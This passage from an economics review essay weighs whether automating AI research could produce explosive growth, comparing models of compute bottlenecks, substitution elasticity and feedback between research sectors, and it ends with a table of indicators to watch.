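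Competition could slow research too. In an appendix model by Aghion and colleagues, each innovation needs a human step, and firms stop paying for that step if rivals will replace the product almost at once. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find a milder effect. Automating research tasks can at first encourage firms to try radical combinations of ideas, but beyond some point faster competition pushes them back toward small improvements.

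### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI research differs from most other research because its product can do some of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when this feedback would keep accelerating AI progress with a fixed number of researchers and computers. For that to happen, AI must take over research tasks fast enough (capability progress) and do more of each task with the same computing power (efficiency progress). With efficiency progress alone, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while capability progress alone spreads the same computers over more and more tasks.

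Each kind of progress must outpace the growth of research effort, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 a year in natural logs, or about 2.4-fold. Efficiency grows by 0.92 a year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the required value of one.

The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The length of these tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, and attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software rather than more computing power. At σ = 0.61, the capability ratio is 3.45.

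Both ratios are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of cases, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. More usefully, he found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

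The calculation counts only the computing that runs AI researchers. Laboratories also need computing for experiments, and that could become the limiting factor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research computing and researchers replace each other, and they get two opposite answers.

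In one version, the input is raw computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that σ is estimated at 2.58. In the other version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and σ is estimated at about zero. An explosion is plausible if σ is above one, but if σ is below one, it would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have caused it.

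The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the version based on experiments, because it holds the number of possible experiments constant.

A σ somewhat below one would still allow a large burst of progress. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers σ = 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This speedup is bounded, but a year's progress would take about 12 days. If researchers account for half of research spending, the maximum speedup at σ = 0.5 would be only twofold.

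Adding workers also can't always shorten the time research takes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which favors an explosion, but notes that training each new generation could take months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, since at some point a project can't be usefully divided any further. Its author still expects automated research to produce an explosion, but possibly later.

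### A network of research sectors

These models of AI laboratories leave out gains that pass between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one kind of research raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

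Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software leads directly to a further 0.8 percent improvement. On its own, this feedback fades. But if the same 1 percent also improves chips by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent improvement in chips improves software by 0.5 percent, the indirect effect through chips adds another 0.25 percent. The total is 1.05 percent, so each round is larger than the last. A field can therefore contribute to explosive growth even if its own feedback is too weak to sustain it.

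In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and just 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough.

That is compatible with Benjamin Jones's limits, which assume the automated share of tasks stays fixed after a single jump. At σ = 0.5, each halving of the human share raises his limit fourfold, so continuing automation keeps raising it. The disagreement is about whether machines can keep halving the human share, and whether experiments and factories can keep up. The six-year result provides little evidence on either question, since it assumes machines already do all software research.

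### Which research tasks are still slow?

Pure mathematics comes closest to having no physical bottleneck, and Benjamin Jones expected that very capable AI could speed it up enormously. Mathematicians can write proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step, so they don't have to wait for experiments.

AI laboratories are harder to automate. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each was automated. In a September 2026 post, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Even if Claude were infinitely good at that 26 percent, the speed-up would be at most about fourfold under Benjamin Jones's formula with σ = 0.5.

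The share of work that people led fell by about a quarter in six months, a pace more striking than the level itself. If that decline continued and came entirely from better software, it would satisfy Tadepalli's capability condition, with a ratio of about 1.7. If only 46 percent of it came from software, the ratio would be 0.8 and the condition would fail. Two figures from one company, based on ratings by its own models, can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the tasks in METR's tests may be easier to automate than a laboratory's actual work.

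Other sciences still depend on slow physical steps. A new drug has to be tested in cells, animals and people, however quickly software designs it. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms whose experts can recognize its false leads. They also cite a 2026 study finding that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. The scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive already, so the difference may not all be due to AI. The narrowing suggests that it hasn't become much easier to choose what to investigate, which Charles Jones lists among the remaining human tasks.

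### Coey's objections to Jones and Tonetti

Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago and leaves out what is new about AI. The best reply to the argument that companies would aim research at the bottlenecks is that they have always had this incentive. Anyone who had found a way to halve the cost of nursing since 1960 would have become rich. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to actual productivity growth, which already includes whatever such efforts achieved. AI would have to make the hard tasks easier to improve through research, since the rewards alone haven't been enough.

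Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving itself, because it doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate all machines improving as fast as computers, which covers rapid progress but not AI progress that speeds itself up. Aghion and colleagues offer a better defense, which is that even an infinitely intelligent AI may have only a modest direct effect on output if physical tasks are essential. Output explodes only if the AI also greatly speeds up invention in physical work, so the outcome depends on the links between sectors that Davidson and colleagues model.

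Another proposal is to add digital workers as a third way to perform each task, alongside people and ordinary machines. They could multiply through investment while the human workforce grows slowly. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital already replaces labor one task at a time, and digital workers are a form of capital. If they can't calm a frightened patient, having more of them doesn't help with that task. Adding them would matter if they spread to new tasks, or multiplied, much faster than earlier machines did.

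Coey's most damaging point is that AI might change the parameters that Jones and Tonetti treat as permanent. By helping scientists find and combine earlier work, AI could raise φ. In the March calibration, the strength of the feedback from income to research and back is 0.95, and growth becomes explosive if it exceeds one. Raising φ from −2 to −1.85 would be enough to cross that threshold, and at −1 the feedback would be 1.43. The best reply is that computers and the internet also made earlier work easier to find, yet ideas kept getting harder to produce. That history justifies starting from the historical value of φ, but it can't rule out a change as small as 0.15.

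### What to watch

National output would probably be among the last indicators to show which path the economy is on. Evidence from laboratories and from the jobs hardest to automate could appear much earlier.

| Observation | Sign of bounded growth | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of AI research tasks | Falls by a shrinking proportion each year | Keeps falling by a quarter or more each year |
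| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls more slowly than research effort grows | Falls faster than research effort grows |
| Research budgets when experiments get cheaper | A smaller share goes to experiments | A larger share goes to experiments |
| Time from a design to a tested drug or material | Hardly changes as design gets cheaper | Falls along with design time |
| Machines at the hardest physical and personal tasks | No usable ability | Steady gains, even from a very low level |
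| Investment as a share of output | Stays near 20% | Rises far above 20% |

A falling price raises an input's share of spending only when σ is above one, so budgets give evidence about σ. The comparison has to use the price of a useful experiment rather than the price of a chip, which can be misleading because useful experiments have grown along with the models. A laboratory could learn more by giving some teams extra AI researchers and others extra computing, then comparing their results. Benjamin Jones recommends similar experiments for measuring σ in other fields.

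The clearest evidence that AI research had become self-sustaining would be software progress that kept accelerating while a laboratory's computing and staff stayed the same. Faster AI progress alone would not prove it, because computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and more computing produces better models even if AI contributes nothing to the research. If progress slowed whenever computing stopped growing, the physical economy would still be limiting how fast AI improves.
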